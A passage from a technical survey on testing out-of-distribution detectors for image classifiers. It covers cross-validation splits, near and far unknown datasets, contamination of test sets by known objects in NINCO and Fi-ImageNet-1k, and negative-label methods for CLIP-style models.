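Testers usually guard against a lucky split with cross-validation. They divide the data into folds, test on each fold in turn after training on the others, and average the results. Ordinary folds don't work for detectors that use outlier exposure, because images of the same unknown class would end up in both training and test sets. DCV-ROOD spreads the images of each known class evenly over the folds but keeps all images of an unknown class in one fold.

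DCV-ROOD's rules for class hierarchies depend on the level at which the model labels objects, so the tester has to decide this before splitting the dataset. If a model labels dog breeds and has trained on cockers and labradors, birds are easy unknowns and a husky is a much harder one. DCV-ROOD therefore takes some of the unknown classes from every family, so that unknowns have known siblings. If the model's label is just "canine", however, a husky is a known object, and treating it as unknown is a labelling mistake. Every breed then has to appear in training. If sampling leaves out the Shih Tzu, the detector may flag it at test time, and the tester will record a false alarm caused by the split.

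To check the method, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues compared eight detectors over 100 random repetitions and noted which differences were statistically significant. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. For detection at a 5% false-alarm rate and a significance level of 0.1, it reproduced each of these differences in an average of 9.86 runs. The averages for other metrics were lower, with a minimum of 8.0. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have been trained on some of the "unknown" classes.

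The procedure has two limits. It divides classes into known and unknown only once, before making the folds, so the average doesn't show how much the result depends on that draw. Measuring this requires repeating the draw and retraining. The paper also states that every family will appear among the unknowns in every fold, which requires at least as many unknown classes per family as there are folds. CIFAR-100 has five classes per family, so using five folds would leave no known classes.

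### Near and far unknowns from the same camera

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is one of two recent datasets whose unknowns vary in how closely they resemble the training classes. It has 3.1 million images of objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, in 444 classes, 387 of them food. It defines four tasks, in which the model learns 7 almond classes, 12 kinds of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 food classes. The remaining food classes serve as near unknowns, and 51 non-food classes, such as glass and stones, serve as far unknowns. Six more non-food classes are reserved for tuning detectors. Unrelated public photographs form an "extreme" group, and simulated camera faults form a synthetic group.

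The size allows a stricter metric, FPR@99, which sets the threshold to accept 99% of known images. Accepting only 95% would make a sorting plant throw away 5% of its good almonds, which is too many. The 99% threshold depends on about 237 of the lowest-scoring known images in the wheat task, but would depend on only 17 of the 1,668 known test images in FGVC-Aircraft.

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He et al., 2025) divides 92 categories of underwater images from Daya Bay, China, into 54 known classes, 26 near out-of-distribution classes and 12 far ones. The known classes are those that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish that can clog a power plant's cooling system. The near classes are related organisms that are rarer or less important to monitor, and the far classes are mostly bubbles, particles and body fragments. Several general image datasets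 form an even more distant group. The split depends on what biologists want to count as well as what looks similar, so the test is realistic, but "near" only loosely means similar in appearance.

The table gives FPR@95 for three familiar scores, where lower is better. "External" means the unrelated public images.

| Score | ICONIC-444: near / far / external | Plankton: near / far / external |
|---|---|---|
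| MSP | 68.8% / 60.7% / 57.2% | 35.3% / 37.3% / 47.4% |
| Energy | 59.8% / 48.6% / 55.5% | 23.6% / 57.4% / 36.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% / 36.9% / 20.4% | 44.6% / 21.4% / 0.0% |

Mahalanobis does worse on near classes than on external images, as the labels suggest. On plankton, it accepted 44.6% of the images of near species but none of the external images, so a test with only external images would have made it look perfect. The best of the 22 detectors on ICONIC-444 was GRAM, which uses activation patterns from intermediate layers. It also accepted far more near images (35.7%) than external ones (0.0%).

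MSP and energy don't follow the order on plankton. This may be partly because Han and colleagues report each detector on the network where it did best, chosen separately for the near and far tests. That choice inflates every detector's results and makes the near and far columns hard to compare, though Mahalanobis had the same network in both. Three other detectors that kept the same network scored 0.3 to 1.5 AUROC points lower on bubbles and particles than on near species, so changing networks doesn't fully explain the reversal.

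With both MSP and energy, the network that did best on near species was the most accurate of the nine, at 96.2%. With energy, the network that did best on the far sets was the least accurate, at 90.5%. This fits the weaker correlation between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found for easy unknowns, although two detectors on one dataset are weak evidence.

Classes that are far apart in a taxonomy can still be hard for a network to tell apart. In the almond task, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts as almonds at the 95% threshold, although the dataset defines both as "far" unknowns. Testers should report results per class as well as per group, because an average of 19.8% for far unknowns hides failures like these.

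### Held-out objects in training backgrounds

Removing every image labelled "dog" from a training set may leave dogs in images with other labels, such as a photograph labelled "sofa" with a dog lying on it. A network trained on enough of these photographs can learn to treat dogs as evidence for sofas. It then gives a test picture of a dog a high sofa logit, and the detector accepts the picture as known. This makes the detector look worse than it is, because the supposedly unknown class was present in training.

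It is unclear how large this effect is in the common benchmarks. A tester can look for it by listing the labels the model gives to the unknown images it accepts. If the model labels most of the accepted dogs as sofas, the sofa photographs need to be checked for dogs. To fix the problem, the tester can search the remaining training images for the held-out class, remove those that show it, and retrain the model to see whether the score changes. Krumpl and colleagues largely avoid the problem by photographing one object at a time against a plain blue background. It is much harder to avoid with object detectors, because their training images usually show many things at once.

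## Collecting images of unfamiliar objects and checking them for known ones

Testers who want to evaluate a network exactly as people will use it can't retrain it without some of its classes, so they have to find images of unknown classes elsewhere. They usually take an existing collection of photographs, such as plants or landscapes, and assume that it shows none of the known classes. This assumption is often wrong for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes cover a large part of what people photograph. Known objects in the collection make a detector of unknowns look worse than it is. Images from another source also differ in style, which can make the detector look better.

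### Known objects among the unknowns

*In or Out?*, by Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, describes two ways known objects can contaminate a collection of unfamiliar ones. In categorical contamination, a whole class in the collection is the same as a known class or falls inside one. For example, the Places dataset has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In incidental contamination, the class is new but an image in it also shows a known object, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". Photographs in the texture class "striped" often show zebras, and many pictures of table knives include a plate.

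Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of eleven common test sets and searched them for ImageNet-1K objects, leaving out unclear images. They found these objects in 59.5% of the images from Places and 2.5% of those from a set of plant photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. In the ImageNet part of Vaze and colleagues' benchmark, they found them in 53.4% of the easy unknowns and 41.6% of the hard ones.

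Comparing class names catches only some of this contamination. Earlier researchers had removed four classes from the Textures dataset because their names matched known classes ("honeycombed" and "honeycomb", for instance), but this only reduced the share of contaminated images from 25.6% to 20.0%. WordNet's hierarchy also has gaps. It doesn't link "police dog" to any other dog class, yet most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds, a known class.

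### How contamination changes FPR@95

Suppose a share $p$ of the test images contains known objects. The detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the real unknowns, so $f$ is the true false positive rate. Out of $N$ images, it accepts $apN$ contaminated ones and $f(1-p)N$ real unknowns. Dividing by $N$ gives the rate that the tester observes:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{observed}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

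A perfect detector has $f = 0$. If it accepts contaminated images as often as ordinary known ones, $a$ is 0.95, and on Places it gets $0.595 \times 0.95 \approx 57\%$.

In practice $a$ is much lower than 0.95. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested EVA02-L, a large and accurate image classifier, on the eleven full datasets and on the images that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their samples. Solving the formula for $a$ gives the last column of this table.

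| Test set | Contaminated share | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample | Implied $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 59% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 50% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 46% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 55% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 41% |

These values of $a$ are rough, because the cleaned samples in the table have only 151 to 309 images and the study reports the best of 21 detectors separately for each set. Picking the lowest FPR on a contaminated set also favours detectors that reject known objects, which pushes $a$ down. But the table shows that testers can't correct an old result by assuming $a = 0.95$, since on Places that would give a true FPR of −77%.

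Small amounts of contamination also matter when the detector is good. On the iNaturalist plants, EVA02-L's false positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.5% after cleaning, so known objects may account for more than half of the apparent errors. The 0.5% is only two of 383 images, though.

### Why stronger models lose more

A stronger model recognises more of the known objects in the background, and the test counts each one as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges, a known class, behind it. A Vision Transformer (ViT), a type of network that often does well on ImageNet, labelled the image "orange" with high confidence. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the flying fox a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector flagged the image. The test counts this as a success for the ResNet-50 and a failure for the ViT.

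Contamination can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a strong model accepts 90% of contaminated images and 20% of real unknowns, while a weak one accepts 60% and 40%. At the contamination level of Places, the strong model has an observed FPR of 62% and the weak one 52%. The weak model ranks higher whenever more than 40% of the images are contaminated, as they are in four of the eleven audited sets.

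Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors on the same model. By the formula, cleaning lowers the observed FPR by $p(a-f)$, so scores improve most for detectors that separate known objects from real unknowns well. For a ViT on Places, the FPR fell by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 19.6 with MSP, so the contaminated test had understated Mahalanobis's advantage. Dividing these drops by $p = 0.595$ shows that Mahalanobis accepted contaminated images about 44 points more often than real unknowns, and MSP about 33 points more often.

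### Recognising the source of a picture

The iNaturalist plants are nearly free of known objects, but they all come from one website and show one kind of subject, so a detector could flag them because of their framing and backgrounds. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, raise this problem for several popular test sets. They suspect that even carefully checked sets differ from ImageNet in hidden ways if their images didn't go through ImageNet's collection process.

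Their own test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, tries to remove the clue. ImageNet-1K is part of a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 classes went through the same process, so the remaining classes can supply unknowns in a similar style. From these candidates, they removed:

- the known classes and all their broader and narrower classes in WordNet, since pictures of "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a known class;
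- all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable ("herbivore" has no link to "cattle");
- classes on the same side of a broad boundary as known ones. A model that knows only dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar kind of thing;
- classes that people confuse with known ones in photographs, such as violas and violins.

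The last step was 20 hours of looking through classes, then six hours of reviewing individual images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. If one person did the final review, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each image, which is probably enough to spot a wrong main subject but not a known object in the background.

To see what detectors respond to, Yang and colleagues compared these unknown classes with ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of known classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by how far the images were from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measuring distance with a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. At similar distances, newer detectors were better at separating the renditions from ordinary images than at separating the unknown classes. These detectors included ViM and ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing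 the energy score. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left the model's answer unchanged, but the picture's ViM and ReAct scores dropped by 38.4% and 39.6% in the ranking.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so its scores can depend only on what the images look like. The detectors still responded strongly to changes in appearance.

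Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were barely better than MSP at detecting the unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD. The study attributes their earlier gains to known images that the model misclassifies. MSP gives low scores to many of these images, so a method that scores them higher gets a better AUROC without detecting more unknowns.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that ImageNet-OOD removes a shortcut. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on it and on NINCO, the test set from *In or Out?*, whose images come mostly from other sources. All eight had a higher FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD, averaging 36.6% against 27.9% on NINCO. The two sets also contain different classes, so style may explain only part of the gap.

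Using the same source has a drawback. Krumpl and colleagues point out that many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they may already have learned from images like those in ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD also has no living things, so it can't test whether a model confuses one animal with another.

### Building NINCO one image at a time

NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues began with classes from existing datasets and photo websites. More than half came from Species, a collection of iNaturalist images, and others came from datasets of food or nursing-home photographs. They chose the classes for variety and difficulty, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a camera might see.

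They then compared each class with ImageNet's definitions. An ImageNet class often has several keywords, and an image that fits any of them counts as known. The Sumatran orangutan counts as known because it fits "orangutan", even though another keyword for the same class is the Latin name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal could stay as an unknown because it isn't in the known class "sea lion".

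Finally, they looked at every image themselves and removed it if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide. They also removed images that didn't show the unknown object, such as photos of animal tracks. To help themselves remember a thousand classes, they displayed a ViT's five most likely answers for each image. This probably made them better at noticing known objects that the ViT recognised than ones it missed, so any known objects still in the dataset are more likely to be ones the ViT missed.

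Because NINCO has named classes, testers can see which unknowns a detector misses. The best combination in the paper, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis score, had a mean FPR@95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, with a range from 0% to 98%:

| Unknown class | Accepted as known | Usual confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
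| Donuts | 84% | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 8% | |
| Gramophone | 0% | |
| Sweet pea | 0% | |

The fur seals look very much like sea lions, but the pictures contain enough information to tell them apart. A ViT trained to name the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. Which classes are missed also depends on the network. With the same score, a pretrained ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) accepted 88% of the gramophones and 92% of the silverfish.

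### Black frames and other unit tests

NINCO comes with 17 unit tests, each a set of 400 artificial images that any detector ought to flag. Some images are a single colour, and others show stripes, noise or the shuffled pixels of a photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. They report the number of failed tests separately from the average over NINCO's classes.

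With the pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image as known, but only 2.8% of images in a random single colour. ViM also accepted all the black, white and grey images, while MSP flagged them all as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis score passed every unit test on the best ViT, but on most other networks both it and ViM failed several.

One possible explanation is that distance to a class mean is a poor measure of typicality when there are many features. With $d$ features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a training image from its own class mean is $d$ on average, so ordinary photographs are fairly far from the centre of their class. An empty image might produce features near the middle of all the training data and so be closer to some class mean than a real photograph is.

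These failures matter because a covered lens or broken camera can produce a black frame. The 400 black images differ only in size, so the test in effect checks one input, and a detector usually passes or fails on all of them. The result is little evidence of how a detector handles other inputs, but a detector that fails the test needs a separate check for blank frames.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the mistakes inside ImageNet

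Rozumnyi and colleagues found images of unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images normally used for testing. Some of these images are mislabelled, and their real subject is not in the label set. For example, a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, is labelled as an electric ray, and clouds are labelled as wool. These images were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, so any systematic differences in style should be small.

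The starting point was ReImageNet, a recent project that relabelled the whole validation set. It had left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Annotators then checked all of them in three stages:

1. Two annotators judged each image separately as unknown, known or ambiguous. To call it unknown, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in the frame. They could consult a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a model ranked as most similar, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label.
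2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image received a verdict only if all three reached agreement, and otherwise counted as ambiguous.

This left 655 unknown images covering 522 different things. Another 962 showed a known object, and 980 were ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had firmly placed outside the label set, 197 (42%) showed a known object. A single round of checking by trained annotators was not reliable enough to rule out known objects.

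With EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each test set, FPR@95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO. The gaps between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the other two sets are far larger than chance could produce with 655 images. None of the 30 classifiers in the study got below 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Better scoring rules also helped less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. For the pretrained ViT, Mahalanobis improved on MSP by 9 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 24 on NINCO.

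The ratio of FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k to FPR@95 on NINCO depends on the model. It is 3.8 for EVA02-L but about 1.35 (80.2% to 59.4%) for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Stronger models have improved much more on NINCO than on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### How much of the difficulty comes from selection

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k is in ImageNet because a person accepted it as an example of the wrong class. Rozumnyi and colleagues present this as an advantage because it guarantees hard images. It also means that the 65.0% miss rate is an estimate for unknown objects that have already fooled a person. A camera in use would also encounter unknown objects that nobody would confuse with a known class, and the test has few of those.

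The results on ImageNet-OOD suggest that selection matters more than style here. Its images also come from ImageNet's collection process, but EVA02-L accepted only 18.8% of them. If removing differences in style were the main reason for the 65.0%, ImageNet-OOD should have been much harder too. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet-OOD excludes all living things, while animals alone make up 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, and because EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K.

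Another test set, ImageNet-O, consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently gave them a known label. In the same study, a ResNet-50 accepted 69.2% of them, but EVA02-L accepted only 18.0%. Images chosen to fool one network may therefore become easy for later ones. The human errors in Fi-ImageNet-1k have so far remained hard for every network, which makes that set more useful as a stress test, though no more representative.

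The training images went through the same process as the validation images and probably contain similar mistakes. If they show something outside the label set at the same rate as the validation images (655 of 50,000, or 1.3%), about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images are affected. As with the dogs on sofas, a network that learned from several Denison barbs labelled as electric rays would tend to accept that fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't examine the training set, so the size of this effect is unknown. Mislabelled training images can't be the only cause, because vision-language models that never trained on ImageNet's labels also accepted over 70% of the images when given only the known class names.

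Testers could measure the effect by searching the training images for the 522 unknown things and reporting results separately for the ones they find. Until someone does, the 65.0% is best read as a result for confusable objects that the model may have trained on to an unknown extent. NINCO's 16.9% is probably closer to what the same model would get on a varied set of unknowns, but it may be too low if the model benefits from differences in style.

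### Checking a new test set

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by photographing the unknown objects with the system's own camera. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues bought pure batches of each material and ran one class at a time through the sorting machine, which they inspected and cleaned after every run. They also trained classifiers on part of the data and used them to flag suspicious images in the rest for a person to check.

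For images that come from elsewhere, the following checks cover both contamination and style:

1. Write down what counts as known, using every synonym in each class definition, and settle borderline cases before looking at any scores.
2. Compare the class lists, including broader and narrower classes, and drop the overlaps. This will miss incidental contamination.
3. Draw 400 random images and have two people search them separately for known objects, without seeing a model's answers. Resolve disagreements with a third person and drop whatever stays unclear. If none of the 400 shows a known object, the true share is probably below about 0.75%.
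4. Compare the contaminated share with the differences that the test has to detect. Contamination can raise FPR by at most $p$, so 2.5% hardly matters when comparing detectors at 30% and 50%, but it matters a lot at 1%. If the share is too high, check every image.
5. After scoring, look again at the unknown images that the detector accepted most confidently, since leftover contamination tends to collect there. Check a similar number of rejected images by the same rule, because removing doubtful images only from the accepted ones makes the detector look better than it is.
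6. Score some clear pictures of known classes from the same source as the unknowns. If the detector flags many more than 5% of them, it is probably reacting to the source. Running it on an untrained network as well shows whether the two sets already differ in simple visual properties.
7. Report the contaminated share, the results for each unknown class and the number of failed unit tests, and publish the list of removed images so that others can repeat the test on the same data.

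## Testing models pretrained on web-scale data

Removing every dog from a labelled dataset makes "dog" a new class only for a network trained from scratch. Many vision models now start from weights pretrained on a much larger collection of images. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned images, many of which must have shown dogs. Fine-tuning CLIP without dogs and then showing it a dog therefore doesn't test how it responds to an unfamiliar animal.

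### Test classes in the pretraining data

Researchers in zero-shot learning ran into this problem before CLIP existed. A zero-shot system has to name classes it had no training images for, using descriptions such as "striped" or "has hooves" to relate them to classes it knows. The image features often came from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Schiele and Akata, 2017) compared the test classes of four standard datasets with the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K and found overlaps in all four. In Animals with Attributes (AWA), six of the ten "unseen" animals were ImageNet classes, including the leopard and the giant panda.

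They then made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them in ImageNet-1K, and reran ten methods. The accuracies below are averages over the ten.

| Dataset | Test classes also in ImageNet-1K | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 47.6% | 47.2% |

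On AWA, the accuracy of the old split's best method fell from 78.6% to 59.9% on the new split. Accuracy hardly changed on the datasets with little overlap, which is consistent with pretraining on the test classes having inflated the old scores. But accuracy didn't fall on aPY, where nearly as large a share of classes overlapped as on AWA. The new split also changed which classes were tested, and since aPY has only 12 test classes, a few easier ones could hide the effect.

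A comparison on SUN avoids this problem because the test classes stay the same. One method scored 62.8% with its original features, which came from a network pretrained on Places, a dataset that shares scene classes with SUN. It scored 59.1% with ImageNet features. Some of that gap may be because scene photographs are better preparation for a scene test. The ranking of methods also changed between the old and new splits, so the overlap may have affected conclusions about which method was best.

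### Three meanings of "unseen"

Xian and colleagues could check for overlap by comparing lists of class names. Captioned web pictures don't come with such a list, so anyone who calls a class "unseen" has to specify which data it is missing from.

| The class is missing from | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| the pretraining data | a machine part with no pictures online | the system flags things that are new to it in every respect |
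| the fine-tuning data | no buses in the street scenes used to fine-tune CLIP | with this pretraining, the training recipe gives a system that flags classes missing from its labelled data |
| the list of names at test time | "bus" deleted from CLIP's list | the system can reject a thing it has no name for, however familiar the thing is |

Testers make a mistake when they use one kind of result to support a different kind of claim. *In or Out?* reports that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps OOD detectors, especially those that use features. The higher scores could come from better features or from the larger datasets containing the test's unknown classes.

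A test based on the list of names is still worth running, because a vehicle's software shouldn't label a horse as a car even if the network has learned from a million pictures of horses. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines OOD relative to the classes in the task, not the pretraining data.

### How a list of names limits CLIP

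CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Classification takes four steps:

1. The user lists the $K$ known class names and puts each into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a truck".
2. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture $x$.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ between the picture and each name.
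4. The name with the highest similarity is the prediction.

None of these steps changes the network's weights, so the list alone determines which classes are known. If the user adds "horse" to a list of street classes, a horse on the road becomes a known object. This makes testing easy, since the tester can hold out a class by deleting its name from the list.

Ming and colleagues' score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), is MSP computed from these similarities, with a temperature $T$:

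$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/T}}$$

Softmax helps here because it measures how much more similar a picture is to the best-matching name than to the others. An unknown picture's highest similarity can be close to that of a known picture, but an unknown picture tends to be about equally similar to every name on the list. Ming and colleagues prove that, if the similarities of unknown pictures are even enough, softmax with a sufficiently high temperature gives an FPR no higher than the raw similarity does. For ordinary classifiers, softmax often makes detection worse, which was the argument for the energy score.

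Longer class lists make the task harder. With the same four collections of unknowns, MCM had an average FPR@95 of 0.3% for a list of 10 ImageNet classes, 2.6% for 20 and 32.6% for 100. A longer list has more names that an unknown object could match. Contamination may also contribute, because more of the objects in the test pictures count as known.

### Adding names for things outside the list

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add a second list of $M$ "negative" names that are not known classes. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the picture's total similarity that goes to the known names:

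$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/T} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j(x)/T}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j(x)$ is the similarity to the $j$-th negative name. Summing over the known names keeps the score high when an image matches several of them. For example, a picture that could be a husky or a malamute gets a low MCM score but a high NegLabel score if both breeds are known.

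The negative names come from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. For each word, the method takes the 5th percentile of its distances to all the known names. It then keeps the 10,000 words with the largest values. It discards words close to a known name because they would match pictures of known classes and cause false alarms. Using a percentile instead of the minimum stops a single odd known name from ruling out a useful word.

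Jiang and colleagues justify the large number of words with a simple model. Suppose a picture of a known class matches each negative word with probability $p_1$, and a picture of an unknown class does so with a higher probability $p_2$, independently for each word. With $M$ words, the expected difference in the number of matches is $M(p_2 - p_1)$, while the random spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. More words therefore separate the two groups better, but only if $p_2$ is higher than $p_1$. When an unknown class closely resembles a known one and all the words are far from both, $p_1$ and $p_2$ may be almost equal.

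A made-up example shows what this means for one picture. The known names are "car", "truck" and "person", and a picture of a horse has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.22 to them. With $T = 0.01$, NegLabel gives these scores:

| Negative names | Score of the horse picture |
|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated words, each with a similarity of 0.10 | 0.95 |
| the same words and "donkey" (0.25) | 0.06 |
| the same words and "horse" (0.29) | 0.001 |

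One name for a similar animal helps far more as a negative label than ten thousand unrelated words. But NegLabel's selection rule tends to discard such names when the similar animal is itself a known class.

This hardly matters on the usual unknowns for ImageNet-1K, because the plants, scenes and textures in them are mostly far from the known classes. NegLabel averaged 94.2% AUROC there, compared with the 91.5% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM.

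### Five vocabularies on the same images

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of unfamiliar objects from ImageNet's validation images, is a much harder test of negative names. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran eight image–text models on it and changed only the negative vocabulary. The first row uses no negative names, for comparison.

| Negative vocabulary | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| none (best of seven scores that use only known names) | 77.8% |
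| 5,000 WordNet words, chosen by NegLabel's method | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories suggested by a language model (the EOE method) | 70.2% |
| about 20 near siblings of each known class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| the WordNet words and the siblings | 58.8% |
| the 522 true labels of the test images | 13.8% |

The images and encoders are the same in every row, so the encoders' features must already contain enough information to separate most of these unknowns from the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the vocabulary, meaning that the detector fails mostly because it hasn't been given the right word.

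No real system is likely to reach the 13.8% lower bound, because doing so requires knowing the answers in advance. The figure also comes from a list with 522 relevant words and no irrelevant ones. A real list that included all the right names would also include thousands of others, and some known pictures would match those. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used more than 40 siblings per class, the mean FPR@95 rose from about 59% to 60.9%. Mixing the true labels into the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from missing names and how much from irrelevant ones.

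Some of the study's choices also make its results look slightly better. It used 5,000 WordNet words instead of the standard 10,000 because that worked better on this test set. The set leaves out objects that the annotators couldn't name.

The best vocabulary depends on the unknowns. On the iNaturalist plants, WordNet gave an FPR@95 of 1.2% and the siblings gave 40.4%. WordNet contains many plant names, so its list may have included some of the right answers. On NINCO, the combined list was best at 40.7%. NegLabel results should therefore be reported with the word list used. If a language model wrote the list, the tester should generate several lists and report the spread of results. For EOE on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the standard deviation was 7.8 points. *NegAS* (2026) applies language-model negatives to object detectors, where the same precautions make sense.

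The experiment does not show how the model handles objects that are missing from the pretraining data. The name "Denison barb" helps only if the model has learned what a Denison barb looks like. For a truly new object, the model might not match the picture to the right name even when given that name.

### Deleting the right name

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) turns any labelled dataset into a test by running each picture twice. In the first run, the model gets a list of all the class names, and the test records which pictures it gets right. In the second run, the list omits the picture's true class, so any answer is an error. Because the same pictures serve as both known and unknown, a detector can't separate the two by style.

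The method depends on complete labels. If a photograph labelled "sofa" also shows a dog, the model can correctly answer "dog" after the tester deletes "sofa", and the test will count that answer as an error. ImageNet has many pictures like this, so the error rates below are probably somewhat too high.

Miller and colleagues tested six image–text classifiers on ImageNet-1K, setting the threshold to keep 95% of the right answers from the first run. Between 46% and 58% of the accepted answers were right, depending on the classifier. These percentages depend on the ratio of errors to right answers, which was 50,000 to between 31,000 and 39,000. The share of errors accepted doesn't depend on that ratio, and it works out to about 69% for CLIP and 53% for LanguageBind, the best of the six. CLIP's AUROC was 79.7% with softmax and 72.2% with raw similarity, which supports Ming and colleagues' argument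 for softmax.

Adding class names so that fewer are missing can make a model worse. Miller and colleagues tried a version of listing every noun in the language by adding WordNet classes related to the ImageNet ones. As the list grew, accuracy fell, and so did the ability to reject pictures whose class was missing. This does not contradict NegLabel, which uses extra names only as evidence for rejecting a picture. Miller and colleagues added them as possible answers, so each gave the model another way to be wrong.

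They also tested random strings such as "braxl" as negative names. Adding 2,500 of them cut the number of wrong answers from ImageBind, another of the six models, from 50,000 to 22,872, because the rest of the pictures matched a nonsense word best. But accuracy on the full list also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%. For some models, the strings removed only errors that already had low scores, which a threshold would have removed anyway.

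### ImageNet-X

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which divides the ImageNet-1K classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones. The classes are grouped by their immediate parent in WordNet and each group is split in half, so that, for example, the Dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees unknown. The thousand classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 classes are alone in their group and have no sibling in the other half.

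The table compares AUROC on ImageNet-X with two older kinds of test, in which all thousand classes are known.

| Method | Plants, textures and OpenImage-O | SSB hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIPN-A (CLIP with extra training to reject names) | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| NegPrompt (negative prompts learned from 16 images per known class) | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |

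NegLabel is the best of the four on the first test and the worst on ImageNet-X, where many unknown classes have a known sibling class. This fits the results on Fi-ImageNet-1k, since words far from every known class don't help much in recognising a Great Pyrenees. The middle column is harder to interpret because about 89% of its images come from the hard part of SSB, where contamination is high and probably lowers the scores.

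Noda and colleagues also ran the methods on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera pictures, with 91 animals as known classes. Given only the class names, CLIP classified 7.6% of the known pictures correctly. CoOp, which tunes the prompt on 16 pictures per class, raised this to 40.8%, but the AUROC of the MCM score fell from 76.4% to 71.4%. Better classification therefore doesn't always bring better detection of unknowns. However, the unknowns here include pictures with no animal, which a detector may reject for reasons unrelated to species.

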